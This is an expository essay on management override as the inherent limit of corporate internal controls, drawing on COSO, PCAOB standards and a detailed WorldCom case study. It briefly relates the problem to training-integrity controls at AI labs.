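# Management override as the limit of corporate internal controls, and what it means for AI training

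## What internal controls are and where override enters

Internal control is the process a company's board, managers and staff use to try to make sure that it works towards its goals, reports truthfully and keeps to the law. It includes routines, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment, and the conduct that the company's leaders expect of others and practise themselves. Management override occurs when a manager overrules those routines for an illegitimate purpose, usually without leaving a record. Standards for internal control acknowledge that this can happen in any organisation, even a well-run one.

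### One payment, four people

Suppose a company buys a machine for $40,000. The head of the production department authorises the purchase by signing an order. Once the machine and the supplier's invoice have arrived, a clerk in the payments office checks the invoice against the order and sends the money. A bookkeeper records the payment in the ledger, the company's running record of its accounts. At the end of the month, a fourth employee, who took no part in the purchase, compares the ledger with the bank's statement and the signed orders, and asks about anything that does not match.

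Accountants call this arrangement segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single person can authorise, carry out and record it. For example, Atlantic Cape Community College's policy, *Segregation of Duties*, gives authorisation, recording, reconciliation (the comparison of records) and custody of the asset to separate people. This protects against fraud because each person lacks some of the powers needed to steal money and hide the theft. The department head could sign an order for a machine that does not exist, but she cannot send the money. The clerk could send the money to his own account, but he would have no signed order to justify the payment and cannot change the ledger. The bookkeeper could falsify an entry, but it would not match the bank's statement. Where an office is too small for four people, the policy relies instead on audit trails, exception reports and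 reviews by a manager or another department.

Now suppose there is no machine, the chief financial officer gives the instruction to pay, and the clerk, the bookkeeper and the reviewer all work for him. He tells the clerk that the paperwork will follow, tells the bookkeeper which account to use, and tells the reviewer that he has looked into the missing order himself. The duties are still formally separate, but all three employees have acted on his word.

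American law on public companies (those whose shares the public can buy) gives management a similar role. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), the Securities Exchange Act requires controls that let people access assets only with management's authorisation and that have the company compare its records with the assets it holds. Access is therefore treated as proper if management has authorised it, and that test alone will not catch a payment that a manager has authorised for a bad reason.

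### COSO and the five components

The usual reference on internal controls is a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). It first appeared as COSO's *Internal Control* (1992), and the current edition is *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). Five professional associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor COSO, a private body that cannot make law. The Treadway Commission was led by James C. Treadway Jr., a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the US markets regulator). Financier Worldwide's *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations returns to its fraud roots* (2017) recounts that the commission studied fraudulent financial reporting for two years and published its findings in October 1987.

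American public companies use the framework because they need a standard for assessing their controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. The SEC implemented this requirement through a rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). The assessment has to use a suitable framework. According to a guide on the legal site FindLaw, the SEC requires that the framework be unbiased, allow consistent measurement, include every relevant factor, and bear on financial reporting. The SEC endorsed COSO's framework by name and also accepted a Canadian and a British one, so companies have a choice. But the outside auditor has to use the same framework as the company's managers, as Burns and Simer (2013) point out in *COSO enhances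 its Internal Control — Integrated Framework*. This gives companies good reason to pick the one auditors already know.

COSO divides internal control into five components. It gives everyone in the organisation some part in them, so the last column below names only those who do most of the work.

| Component | What it consists of | Who mainly operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | The standards, structures and conduct of leaders on which all other controls depend | The board and senior managers |
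| Risk assessment | Finding and analysing whatever could keep the organisation from its objectives, fraud included | Managers at each level |
| Control activities | Approvals, reconciliations, segregation of duties and similar checks, by hand or by software | Staff and their direct managers |
| Information and communication | Getting reliable information to the people who need it, inside and outside the organisation | Managers, and every employee who reports a problem upwards |
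| Monitoring activities | Checking that all five components exist and work | Managers day to day, internal auditors in separate reviews |

The four people who handled the $40,000 payment were all performing control activities. Whether they would have stood up to the chief financial officer depends more on the control environment, the moral side of which is called tone at the top. O'Reilly's *Control Environment*, a textbook chapter, compares the control environment to a trump card because it is hard to imagine an effective system with a defective one. In its 1992 edition, COSO made chief executives "ultimately responsible" for the whole system and urged them to treat it as their own. Managers appear in every row of the table. The board oversees them but runs few controls itself, and COSO does not count outside auditors or regulators as part of the system.

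Companies also have to grade the flaws they find. The most serious grade in American financial reporting is the material weakness, a control deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement (an error or falsehood large enough to matter to investors) will not be prevented or detected. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* added the term to the agency's rules in 2007. The grade depends on what could go wrong. In one of its worked illustrations, COSO describes a company with several material weaknesses but no known misstatement, and still rates its system as ineffective. More importantly for override, COSO also accepts that a company with an effective system may have a manager who is willing and able to override it. A favourable report on a company's controls is therefore no evidence that its leaders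 don't override them.

### What reasonable assurance promises

An effective system gives what COSO calls reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence that the organisation will meet its objectives. COSO lists six reasons why the confidence can never be complete:

- the objectives themselves may be unsuitable;
- human judgement can be faulty or biased;
- controls break down through ordinary human error;
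- management can override controls;
- managers, staff or outsiders can get round controls through collusion;
- events beyond the organisation's control can intervene.

The 1992 edition also counted cost, because an organisation will not pay for a control that costs more than the loss it might prevent.

COSO puts no percentage on reasonable assurance, but it says the phrase should not suggest frequent failure, because many controls overlap, so one may catch what another misses, and because the daily work of people throughout an organisation already aims at its objectives. Controls offer less assurance for commercial goals. Managers can use controls to see whether the company is on course for its profit target, but controls cannot ensure that the company reaches it.

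Both grounds are sound for error but much weaker for override. A manager who overrides a control is pursuing an aim of his own, so his daily work does not help, and overlapping controls may all depend on people who report to him. COSO also addresses the assurance to senior management and the board. If the chief executive is the one defeating the controls, he already knows they are failing, and the board is relying on a system whose operator is deceiving it.

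### Override, intervention, collusion and error

COSO defines management override as "overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes", either for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. The motives it lists are mostly commercial. They include inflating revenue to cover an unexpected fall in market share, meeting an unrealistic budget, raising the company's value before a share sale, earning a bonus, appearing to keep the terms of a loan, and hiding a breach of the law. For example, a sales director whose bonus depends on the year's revenue commits management override by having an assistant issue an invoice for goods that nobody ordered.

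Management intervention is a departure from prescribed controls for a legitimate purpose. For example, if a flood closes a factory on a Sunday, the operations director might hire pumps without the three quotations that company policy requires, write down why, and tell the finance department on Monday. COSO considers some provision for this necessary in every system, because nobody can foresee every condition when designing a process.

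Collusion occurs when two or more people work together to defeat a control that would stop any one of them alone. An employee who checks invoices might approve inflated ones from a supplier and take a share of the excess. COSO also describes collusion on a larger scale, in which several layers of sales managers work together to make reported results meet their budget.

Plain error involves no improper purpose. COSO gives the example of a supervisor who is supposed to investigate unusual items but forgets, or gives up too early. Temporary staff covering for a sick colleague may perform a check wrongly, and a company may change its software before anyone has learned to recognise signs that an automated check has stopped working.

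Error and collusion are fairly easy to tell from override, at least in principle. An error is unintended, and collusion needs at least two willing people, whereas a senior manager can override a control alone or through subordinates who don't know what their instructions are for. Intervention is harder to tell from override because the difference is one of purpose, which an observer cannot see. The operations director and a dishonest colleague might both skip the same three quotations on the same day. COSO offers disclosure as the outward sign, because interventions are "generally overt" while managers "usually" leave overrides undocumented. These are only tendencies, since a dishonest manager can file a respectable explanation and an honest one can forget to file anything. A company cannot avoid the problem by forbidding all exceptions, since it will need some of them.

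### From 1992 to 2013

The framework has covered override since its first edition in 1992. That edition gives almost the same definition as the current one, lists the same six motives, and warns that dishonest managers may cover their tracks by ignoring or stifling what subordinates tell them. COSO judged that the audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor, was often in the best position within a company to notice override by top managers and act on it. It also recognized that chief executives influence the choice of directors, which weakens this remedy. One experienced director said he turns down any board seat if he doubts the chief executive's integrity, which protects him but may leave the seat to someone less careful.

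The 1992 edition did not require organisations to look for override, and COSO later acknowledged that fraud had been less prominent in it. The 2013 revision, which followed the scandals of the early 2000s and a decade of Sarbanes-Oxley reporting, broke the five components down into 17 principles. The eighth requires an organisation to consider the potential for fraud when it assesses its risks. Burns and Simer quote the matters it should consider, including its "vulnerability to management override" and possible schemes to get round existing controls. An effective system needs every relevant principle to be present and working, so a company that never considers the potential for fraud can no longer call its controls effective under the framework. COSO treated the 1992 edition as superseded after December 15, 2014.

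The definition also became slightly broader. In 1992 it referred to a manager who aimed to improve the appearance of the company's "financial condition or compliance status"; in 2013 this became "performance or compliance". The public draft of the revision, COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2012), uses the new wording in its chapter on limitations and the old wording in its glossary. The change fits with COSO's extension of its reporting objectives, in the same revision, from financial statements to non-financial and internal reports. The definition now covers a manager who falsifies a safety record as clearly as one who falsifies the accounts.

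In an example that COSO published alongside the revision, management carries out the new assessment and considers how individuals might circumvent or override the company's controls. Managers are well placed to judge that risk among the employees below them, but when the risk comes from the chief executive, they are assessing their own superior or themselves.

### Why the question arises for AI labs

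The same structure can protect things other than money. COSO offers its framework to organisations of every kind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adapted the 17 principles to government in its 2013 draft of *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, where it wrote that "people are what make internal control work". Companies that develop AI models, or AI labs, have a training pipeline to protect, which is the sequence of data, code, objectives, training runs and tests that produces a model. Training-integrity controls are procedures meant to ensure that a lab trains a model only with approved data, objectives and changes. Like the controls on the $40,000 payment, they work when one employee can refuse or report what another has proposed. If the lab's leader wants an unapproved change, the employees who would have to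 refuse it work for that leader.

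## How senior managers override controls

Senior managers can usually change a company's accounts themselves, and they supervise the other people who can. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American public companies. According to its standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, three conditions are generally present when people commit fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to justify it to themselves. Missing or weak controls provide an opportunity, and so does a manager's ability to override good ones. Managers can alter the records themselves, order employees to do it, or ask for their help. They usually then hide the fraud by withholding evidence, giving false answers or falsifying documents, and auditors are not experts in spotting forgeries.

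A manager can get past a control in at least six ways, each of which leaves a different trace. Most of the examples below come from WorldCom, an American telephone company whose staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Three directors who were new to the board investigated, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) draws on emails, ledgers and interviews with staff. They could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers; the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan; or the two senior accountants under Sullivan, David Myers (the controller) and Buford Yates (the director of general accounting). Their account of who ordered what therefore rests on documents and other people's recollections.

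### Entries and estimates

The most direct route is to order a false journal entry, a record that changes account balances. Every entry should be supported by a document, such as an invoice or a calculation, which somebody should check before the entry is made. An executive who dislikes the quarter's result works out what change he needs and tells the accounting staff which accounts to alter. WorldCom's general accounting group would enter hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of a phone call or an email. The only support on file for one $239 million entry was a Post-it note with the figure written on it. False entries stay in the ledger, and auditors can search for features like those of WorldCom's, which were very large, often in round figures, and made in the weeks after the quarter had ended. But the entry normally carries the name of the employee who typed it, so the only link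 to the executive may be an email or someone's memory.

Biasing an estimate is harder to detect. An executive can choose the estimate that produces the profit he wants instead of the one the evidence supports. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its calls, and their bills could arrive months later, so it set aside an estimated amount, called an accrual. If the bills came in lower, accounting rules required WorldCom to release the excess at once, which reduced its reported costs for that quarter. WorldCom used improper releases to cut its reported costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. Managers released accruals without analysis, saved excess amounts for bad quarters, and used amounts set aside for other purposes, such as taxes.

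A wrong estimate alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest estimates can also turn out wrong. Beresford and colleagues could not say what the accruals for international calls should have been, so they judged the process. Finance executives had ordered the releases without any supporting analysis, and the employees who managed the accounts believed that too little was left. One of those employees later calculated that his accounts had been about $383 million short in March 2000. The managers of the domestic accounts resisted some of the orders, but they had themselves been holding back excess accruals to smooth the results. That also broke the rules, though they told the investigators they saw nothing wrong with it.

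### Transactions, documents and exceptions

A company normally puts large deals through fixed steps, and a deal with one of its directors should go to the rest of the board, but an executive can bypass this process. In 2001 Ebbers agreed to lease a company jet to Stiles Kellett, who chaired the board committee that set Ebbers's pay. The investigators judged the rent to be below market, and neither man told the board or the public about the lease. Kellett's committee also approved large loans to Ebbers and asked the full board to ratify them only after Ebbers had received the money. Transactions like these leave a record of contracts and payments, but no record of prior approval where there should be one.

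A more elaborate method is to use false documents. Many controls depend on comparing papers from different people, on the assumption that they would not all lie. An executive can defeat the comparison by colluding with another party, who supplies what he needs. COSO mentions false purchase orders and sales invoices. The PCAOB adds that several employees may give an auditor the same misleading explanation, and that an outside party may confirm something untrue, as happened at Wirecard. The auditor's file then looks complete, and the evidence of fraud is in the other party's records or in the original that the false document replaced.

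In the autumn of 2001, WorldCom's staff prepared a separate version of the monthly revenue report for Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor. This version moved $211 million out of a schedule of head-office adjustments and spread it across the sales regions and across three months, which removed a suspicious jump in September. Managers kept using the unaltered report, and emails referred to Andersen's version as "special". Stephanie Scott, the vice president who gave it to Andersen, told the investigators that the changes corrected misclassified items. Three colleagues contradicted her, and the emails support their account.

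Granting an exception is the form of override closest to management intervention, in which a manager waives a rule for a good reason and records it. An executive can use the same power to allow what the rule was meant to prevent, or a board can grant the exception for him, as Enron's did. He can also change the rule so that no exception is needed. WorldCom used to wait 24 months before releasing an accrual for a bill that had come in low, in case the supplier corrected it. In early 2000 it shortened the wait to 12 months, and late that year to 90 days, which freed about $70 million. A manager in the domestic group had suggested the first change, Myers had approved it, and the group told Andersen about both. Some staff thought 90 days was reasonable because suppliers seldom billed later than that. The investigators concluded, as best they could determine, that the first change came from head-office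 pressure for more releases. Exceptions and rule changes like these are documented and look legitimate, so an outsider has to infer the motive from their timing.

### What the board and the auditors see

An executive can also restrict who reads the records instead of altering them. Auditors and directors should receive whatever they need for their work, but in practice they ask managers for it. Myers refused Andersen access to WorldCom's computerised ledger, where most of the false entries were easy to see. In July 2001 he had the employee in charge of the system's security block internal auditors from seeing the head-office adjustments. Sullivan gave the board polished presentations, and its audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. In May 2002 the chief operating officer wanted to show the directors that about half of the year's capital budget, $2.5 billion, belonged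 to "Corporate" rather than to operations, but Sullivan persuaded him to drop the breakdown.

Staff also adjusted figures that might have prompted questions. In September 2001 the budget group followed instructions to retroactively cut the year's budget for carrying calls by $2.7 billion, so that the falsely low costs would no longer look out of line with the budget.

When managers override controls by withholding information, the refusal is itself evidence, and the person refused already knows about it. Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, knew that the company was denying it records and access to employees, but did not tell the audit committee. Every quarter, Andersen also accepted a letter in which Ebbers, Sullivan and Myers, among others, stated that they had made all financial records available.

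### WorldCom's line costs

Line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to other carriers, made up about half of its expenses. In the late 1990s it signed long leases for network capacity, expecting traffic that never came, and it had to pay whether it used the lines or not. Investors watched line costs as a share of revenue, which WorldCom kept reporting as about 42%. By the end of 2000 the true figure was rising towards 50%, and WorldCom had almost used up the accruals it was releasing to keep the reported figure down. In its complaint against Myers, the SEC alleged that senior managers thought further releases were too likely to be discovered.

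They turned to capitalisation, which means recording a cost as an asset. If a company pays $100 to rent a line, its profit for the quarter falls by $100. If it spends $100 on equipment that will last ten years, it records an asset and charges about $10 a year against profit. Relabelling rent as equipment therefore raises profit immediately without changing the cash spent. In July 2000, a manager had suggested capitalising the cost of the unused capacity, but Yates and Myers had rejected the idea because they could find no support in accounting rules.

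On April 17, 2001, the network managers reported that they could not bring the ratio down. Three days later Troy Normand, an accountant under Yates, gave a colleague one page of amounts and account numbers, and she moved $771 million out of line costs and labeled it "prepaid capacity". On April 26 WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%. Similar entries followed in each of the next four quarters. The table shows their effect, according to the SEC's October 2002 complaint against Normand and his colleague Betty Vinson.

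| Period | Line costs reported ($m) | Actual line costs ($m) | Pre-tax result reported ($m) | Actual pre-tax result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2001 | 4,108 | 4,879 | 988 | 217 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 3,730 | 4,290 | 159 | −401 |
| Third quarter 2001 | 3,745 | 4,488 | 845 | 102 |
| Full year 2001 | 14,739 | 17,754 | 2,393 | −622 |
| First quarter 2002 | 3,479 | 4,297 | 240 | −578 |

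The entries turned a loss of $622 million for 2001 into a profit of almost $2.4 billion. In its first complaint, filed the day after WorldCom disclosed the problem, the SEC put that loss at $662 million. The later figures total $3.833 billion over the five quarters. Beresford and colleagues count $3.883 billion because they include $50 million that staff moved between expense categories without changing profit. They class only $3.506 billion of their total as capitalised costs, and most of the rest as further accrual releases. According to the SEC's account of its amended complaint, WorldCom acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion, including the earlier releases and other false entries.

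The new "assets" also had to appear in other departments' records. WorldCom normally approved and tracked capital spending with an Authorization for Expenditure form, but these entries had none. The property accounting group had to create matching assets by hand, and the capital reporting group had to add the amounts to the figures for the press. In the third quarter, Myers gave the head of capital reporting the amount to add on a Post-it note. When Andersen planned to test the account that held the first two quarters' entries, the property group moved the amounts elsewhere. It split the first $544 million into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each and labelled them "SS Capacity", after Scott Sullivan.

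According to witnesses and documents, Sullivan decided on the entries, and Myers and Yates passed on his orders. In 2003, the investigators had less evidence about Ebbers. Sullivan had told a director that Ebbers would have known the amount to within $100 million, but the investigators had no direct evidence that he did. A jury convicted Ebbers of securities fraud and conspiracy in 2005.

### Why the staff complied

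Dozens of people in several departments handled these entries or dealt with their effects, and many suspected something was wrong. They told investigators they went along because WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and they expected to lose their jobs if they objected. The head of capital reporting also feared for his immigration status. When one employee asked Yates about a discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed the numbers to the auditors.

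Others trusted Sullivan, who had won a magazine's award for finance chiefs in 1998, and assumed he had found a legitimate accounting treatment they did not know about. They could do little to check, because each group saw only its own accounts. So when a manager complained that his accruals were too low, Sullivan could answer that the company as a whole had enough. Some accountants, including qualified ones, thought their job was simply to enter numbers. The colleague who made the first $771 million entry often booked amounts that large without detailed support and did not worry about it.

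Employees also felt they had nowhere to complain. Internal audit reported largely to Sullivan. The investigators learned of only two complaints to the personnel department about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, told Andersen's British office about a $33.6 million release he could not support. Andersen's American team accepted senior managers' explanation, and Myers reprimanded Brabbs.

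People who took part in a fraud have good reason to emphasise fear and trust afterwards, so these explanations may excuse them too much. The SEC alleged that Vinson and Normand knew the entries were improper or were reckless in not knowing. Emails from the time do confirm the bullying, but they also show that some managers understood what they were doing. Yates wrote to Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" after receiving a spending report for March 2002 that left out the latest false entry.

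Many employees refused, but it usually made no difference because Sullivan needed only one person with access to the ledger to agree. Timothy Schneberger, who managed international costs, would not release $370 million or even give Myers and Yates the account number. Vinson got the number from a junior analyst in his group, and general accounting made the entry. The head of finance in the wireless division repeatedly refused to reduce her costs by $150 million without support, and general accounting made the reduction. In April 2002 Normand would not ask his staff to make the quarter's entry, the director of property accounting also refused, and Vinson made it herself two weeks later.

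One refusal did hold late in 2000, when the domestic group turned down a request to release another $60 million to $70 million. Two senior executives outside the finance hierarchy, including the chief operating officer, supported that decision. Myers and Yates stopped asking that group for releases, but the next quarter they began capitalising line costs.

### How internal audit found the entries

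WorldCom's internal audit team came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, during a review of capital spending. One chart attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate", nearly as much as the $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. An audit manager, Glyn Smith, asked what the projects were. Investigators could not establish what he was told, but someone soon cut the figure to $204 million, and the final report mentioned in a footnote that it excluded line costs. The auditors were reviewing operations rather than financial statements, partly to avoid duplicating Andersen's work. One employee said they also did not want to seem to be investigating the area run by Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer.

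Ebbers resigned in April 2002, and KPMG replaced Andersen as outside auditor. In late May Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, moved up a follow-up review and extended it to the accounting. On May 29 the head of capital reporting told Cooper's team that "prepaid capacity" explained a difference between two reports. Myers suggested this was hardly worth auditing. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter so that managers could clean things up first, but she continued. Gene Morse, one of her managers, gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found the first prepaid capacity entry. Robert Pierson, the director of expense operations under the chief operating officer, had independently found the entries in about ten minutes once he had full access.

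On June 17 Cooper and Smith went to Vinson, who said she had made an entry but did not know what it was for. Yates said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. Cooper had already alerted the chair of the audit committee and KPMG's lead partner, who both encouraged her to continue. WorldCom announced the misstatement on June 25 and dismissed Sullivan.

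Cooper's persistence mattered, but so did the changes around her. The chief executive had left, the new outside auditor had no earlier opinion to defend, and Cooper's team could finally read the ledger, which had contained the same entries for more than a year.

### The common element

At WorldCom, staff made the entries, the property group recorded assets, capital reporting reconciled its figures with the property group's, and Andersen received its monthly revenue report. An outsider checking these procedures would often have found that they had been carried out. The PCAOB describes override as getting past controls that otherwise appear to work. All six routes depend on this appearance. Someone still enters, approves, reconciles or reports, but that person is obeying the executive the control is supposed to restrain.

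## Why adding more controls does not remove the risk

The obvious response to an override is to add a control. After WorldCom, for example, a company might require a second accountant to approve every large journal entry. That would have stopped Betty Vinson from making the false entries alone, but the second accountant would also have worked for Scott Sullivan. According to PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal controls, companies can build in safeguards that "reduce, though not eliminate" the risk from collusion and override. The argument for this limit has four premises:

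1. People operate every control, or administer the system that operates it.
2. Inside a company, those people answer to senior management.
3. Anyone who can direct, replace or misinform the operator of a control can defeat it.
4. A further control inside the same hierarchy has the same weakness.

If all four hold, a company cannot remove the risk by adding controls that its own managers run. But each has exceptions, and in those cases an extra control does some good.

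### Automated controls

A payment system that rejects any invoice without a matching order leaves no clerk for an executive to pressure. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), the current edition of its rules for federal agencies, treats automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. Override, however, is deliberate. Somebody decides who may use the system, what its rules are and when they change, and the GAO warns that automated controls are only reliable if the agency also controls those decisions. It tells agencies to divide duties among their technical staff so that no individual can override an automated process. People therefore still administer the control, but they do so when they configure the system rather than each time it handles a payment. David Myers exploited this at WorldCom when he had the ledger's security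 administrator block the internal auditors.

Automation can make override harder, for example if any change to the payment rules requires two administrators and leaves a log that neither can delete. But it can make override easier if software has replaced the clerk, the bookkeeper and the reviewer, because the executive may then need help from one administrator instead of three employees. Automated AI research raises the same concern because it involves fewer human helpers.

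### Operators who answer to the board

The PCAOB defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise. The people who operate financial controls therefore answer to senior management almost by definition. But the definition also gives the board a part in carrying out the process. A company can have its head of internal audit report to the audit committee, and let the committee decide her pay and whether she keeps her job. An executive then can't simply order her to ignore a problem. The PCAOB also suggests that smaller companies, whose senior managers often perform controls themselves, might rely on closer oversight by the audit committee. These arrangements limit the argument to controls whose operators depend on the executive.

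The exception's value depends on the directors. They learn most of what they know about the company from its managers, so an executive who cannot direct them may still misinform them, as Sullivan did. COSO adds that a company with weak processes for choosing and evaluating directors may get poor oversight. It places those processes outside internal control, so adding controls lower in the company will not fix a weak board.

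### Professional duty

Some operators also owe duties that their employer cannot cancel. A qualified accountant who falsifies a ledger may lose her licence, which gives her a reason to refuse that a frightened clerk lacks. But the PCAOB warns in its fraud standard that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, and that they justify it to themselves more easily as the pressure grows. Managers may not see a false figure as fraud. They can regard it as an aggressive reading of a complicated rule, or as a temporary misstatement that next quarter's results will put right. An accountant with a strong sense of duty may still believe the same explanation and be wrong about the facts.

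The pressure does not always come from formal rank, either. *Management Override*, a notice to local governments from the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, also describes people who override controls through a strong personality, or because they have "too many important things to do" to follow procedures.

Professional duty makes some people refuse, but a refusal protects the company only if the executive can't bypass it, as Sullivan usually could at WorldCom. Under *AS 2201*, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority to perform it effectively. On a strict reading, many employees who review their own chief financial officer's decisions lack that authority.

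### One more control in the same hierarchy

Suppose a company hires a compliance officer to check the reviewer's work. If she reports to the chief financial officer, he can direct, replace or misinform her too. If she reports to the chief executive instead, she can check the chief financial officer more effectively, but she still can't check the chief executive. Adding another officer to watch her leaves the same problem, because everyone in the hierarchy ultimately reports to the chief executive.

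The PCAOB expects companies to have controls aimed at override. Examples include controls over unusual transactions, late journal entries, deals with related parties and important estimates, and measures that reduce managers' incentive to falsify results. These are more useful against override than general controls, which may not address it at all. Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, gives the example of batch totals, which add up a group of transactions to check whether any amounts have changed. They may catch a wrong amount but do nothing about collusion. He adds that designers cannot predict every error or irregularity, so they keep learning from experience that new controls are needed. This matters especially for override, which the PCAOB describes as unpredictable.

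According to *Internal Control Weaknesses That Contribute to Occupational Fraud*, an infographic on fraud cases, small companies are more likely to lack controls and large ones are more likely to have them overridden. This fits the argument that adding controls does not remove the risk, since a company must have controls before anyone can override them, but it does not mean that large companies suffer more fraud.

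An additional control has the same kind of weakness as the others, but it may still reduce the risk. It can add one more person who has to stay silent about an override, and how much that helps depends on who that person is.

### An illustrative model of helpers

Suppose a scheme needs *m* helpers, each of them independently reports it with probability *r*, and a single report ends it. The scheme stays hidden only if every helper stays silent, which has probability (1 − *r*)^*m*, so the chance that somebody reports it is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same expression for the rate at which a conspiracy with a given number of members comes to light. The values of *r* below are invented for illustration.

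A clerk who authorised, made, recorded and reviewed the $40,000 payment for the machine himself would need no helpers. Under segregation of duties, he has to recruit three colleagues who do not work for him and whom he did not choose, so let *r* be 0.2. The chief financial officer needs the same three people, but he can give them orders, fill their jobs with people who are loyal or afraid, and transfer anyone who objects, so for him let *r* be 0.02.

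| Helpers needed (*m*) | Chance the clerk's scheme stays hidden (*r* = 0.2) | Chance the executive's scheme stays hidden (*r* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 94% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 110 | practically 0% | 11% |

Segregation of duties roughly halves the clerk's chance of success but lowers the executive's by only six percentage points. If the company adds controls until the scheme needs ten helpers, the clerk's chance drops to about 11% and the executive's to about 82%. The scheme would have to need about 110 helpers before the executive's chance fell to 11%. The chance never reaches zero unless at least one helper is certain to report.

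The GAO accepts that segregation of duties can reduce the risk of override but cannot absolutely prevent it, because people can collude. That explanation understates the executive's advantage, because his helpers need not know they are helping with a fraud. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which presents an earlier version of the conspiracy model, counts only people who know about the deception as conspirators. If seven of the ten helpers believe an innocent explanation, *m* falls to three, and the scheme has a 51% chance of staying hidden even at *r* = 0.2.

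The model's weakest assumption is that the helpers act independently. In the 1970s, accounting researchers also tried to calculate the reliability of a set of controls by multiplying probabilities. Vasarhelyi recounts the doubts about this method and cites an earlier view that a control system "collapses with collusion". Override creates a similar problem because one executive influences all the helpers at once. Suppose the whole staff is equally likely to be frightened, with *r* at 0.02, or confident, with *r* at 0.38. The average *r* is still 0.2, but the chance that ten helpers all stay silent rises from 11% to 41%.

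Reports can also fail, as the complaints to WorldCom's personnel department did. If an executive can suppress three out of four reports, the effective *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and a scheme with ten helpers has a 60% chance of staying hidden.

The executive's risk of being reported grows over time. If ten hand-picked helpers decide afresh every quarter whether to report, the 82% chance that none of them does falls to 36% after five quarters, which is how long WorldCom capitalised line costs. This may overstate the risk, because people who have kept quiet for a year have something to hide themselves.

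### Preventing, raising the cost and detecting

Auditors divide controls into preventive ones, which stop a false entry or payment before it happens, and detective ones, which find it afterwards. A control can also make override harder or riskier without stopping it.

To prevent override, a control has to require a step that the executive cannot perform. For example, a company could instruct its bank to hold any payment above $25,000 until an outside director signs for it. The chief financial officer cannot sign in her place, but he can show her a false invoice or split a $40,000 payment into two of $20,000. The control prevents one method of override but leaves others open. The GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally cost less and work well against fraud, but that advice assumes managers want the controls to work.

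Most controls added inside the hierarchy make override harder, because the executive has to involve more people, produce more documents and remember more lies. This may discourage him, but it could also lead him to attempt something bigger. *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives* (Jones, 1996) modelled an employee who plans a theft and approaches colleagues, who can join, refuse or report him. As collusion became more costly, the amount needed to make the theft worthwhile rose, and so did the probability of collusion. Jones concluded that segregation of duties might merely increase the amount stolen. Her model is theoretical and covers ordinary employees, so it only suggests what executives might do.

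To detect override, a company needs a record that the executive cannot alter and a reader he does not control. For example, a bank could send its statements straight to the audit committee. The payment would still go out, but the committee could compare the statement with the ledger. The GAO notes that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected, so the reader must also be able to act or reach someone who can. WorldCom's ledger held the evidence, but managers kept the outside auditor away from it. Detection can also prevent some fraud, since people who expect to be caught and prosecuted are less likely to try it.

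### What "inherent" means

The limit is inherent because the executive has authority over the people who run the controls, however well the controls are designed. If those people all depend on one executive, the board cannot be certain that he has not overridden the controls just because no one has reported it, no matter how many controls the company has.

Controls still catch errors and make fraud much harder for clerks, and companies that have them tend to report lower fraud losses. Managers can override controls, but that does not mean they often do. How often depends on who leads companies and what tempts them.

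The model gives a rough estimate of how much assurance a board loses when an executive picks the helpers. Suppose the directors initially think there is a 5% chance that an executive is running a scheme with ten helpers, and nobody reports anything. If each helper would have reported the scheme with probability 0.2, the directors can reasonably lower their estimate to about 0.6%. If the executive picked helpers who would each have reported it with probability 0.02, the directors can lower their estimate only to about 4%.

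## How often top executives are involved in fraud

Nobody can count how often executives override controls, because a successful override stays hidden. Researchers instead count the frauds that come to light and record whom investigators held responsible. The SEC named the chief executive or the chief financial officer in 89% of the accounting fraud cases it made public between 1998 and 2007. That seems to contradict a worldwide survey of fraud examiners published in 2026, in which owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds.

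### Executives in SEC cases

COSO has sponsored two studies of financial statement fraud, which means deliberately misstating a company's accounts by a material amount. For the later study, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) read all 1,759 of the SEC's enforcement releases on accounting and auditing from 1998 to 2007. These releases summarise the SEC's actions against companies and individuals. The team kept the 347 companies that the SEC had accused of breaking its main anti-fraud rules. Breaking those rules generally requires an intent to deceive, so this excluded honest errors.

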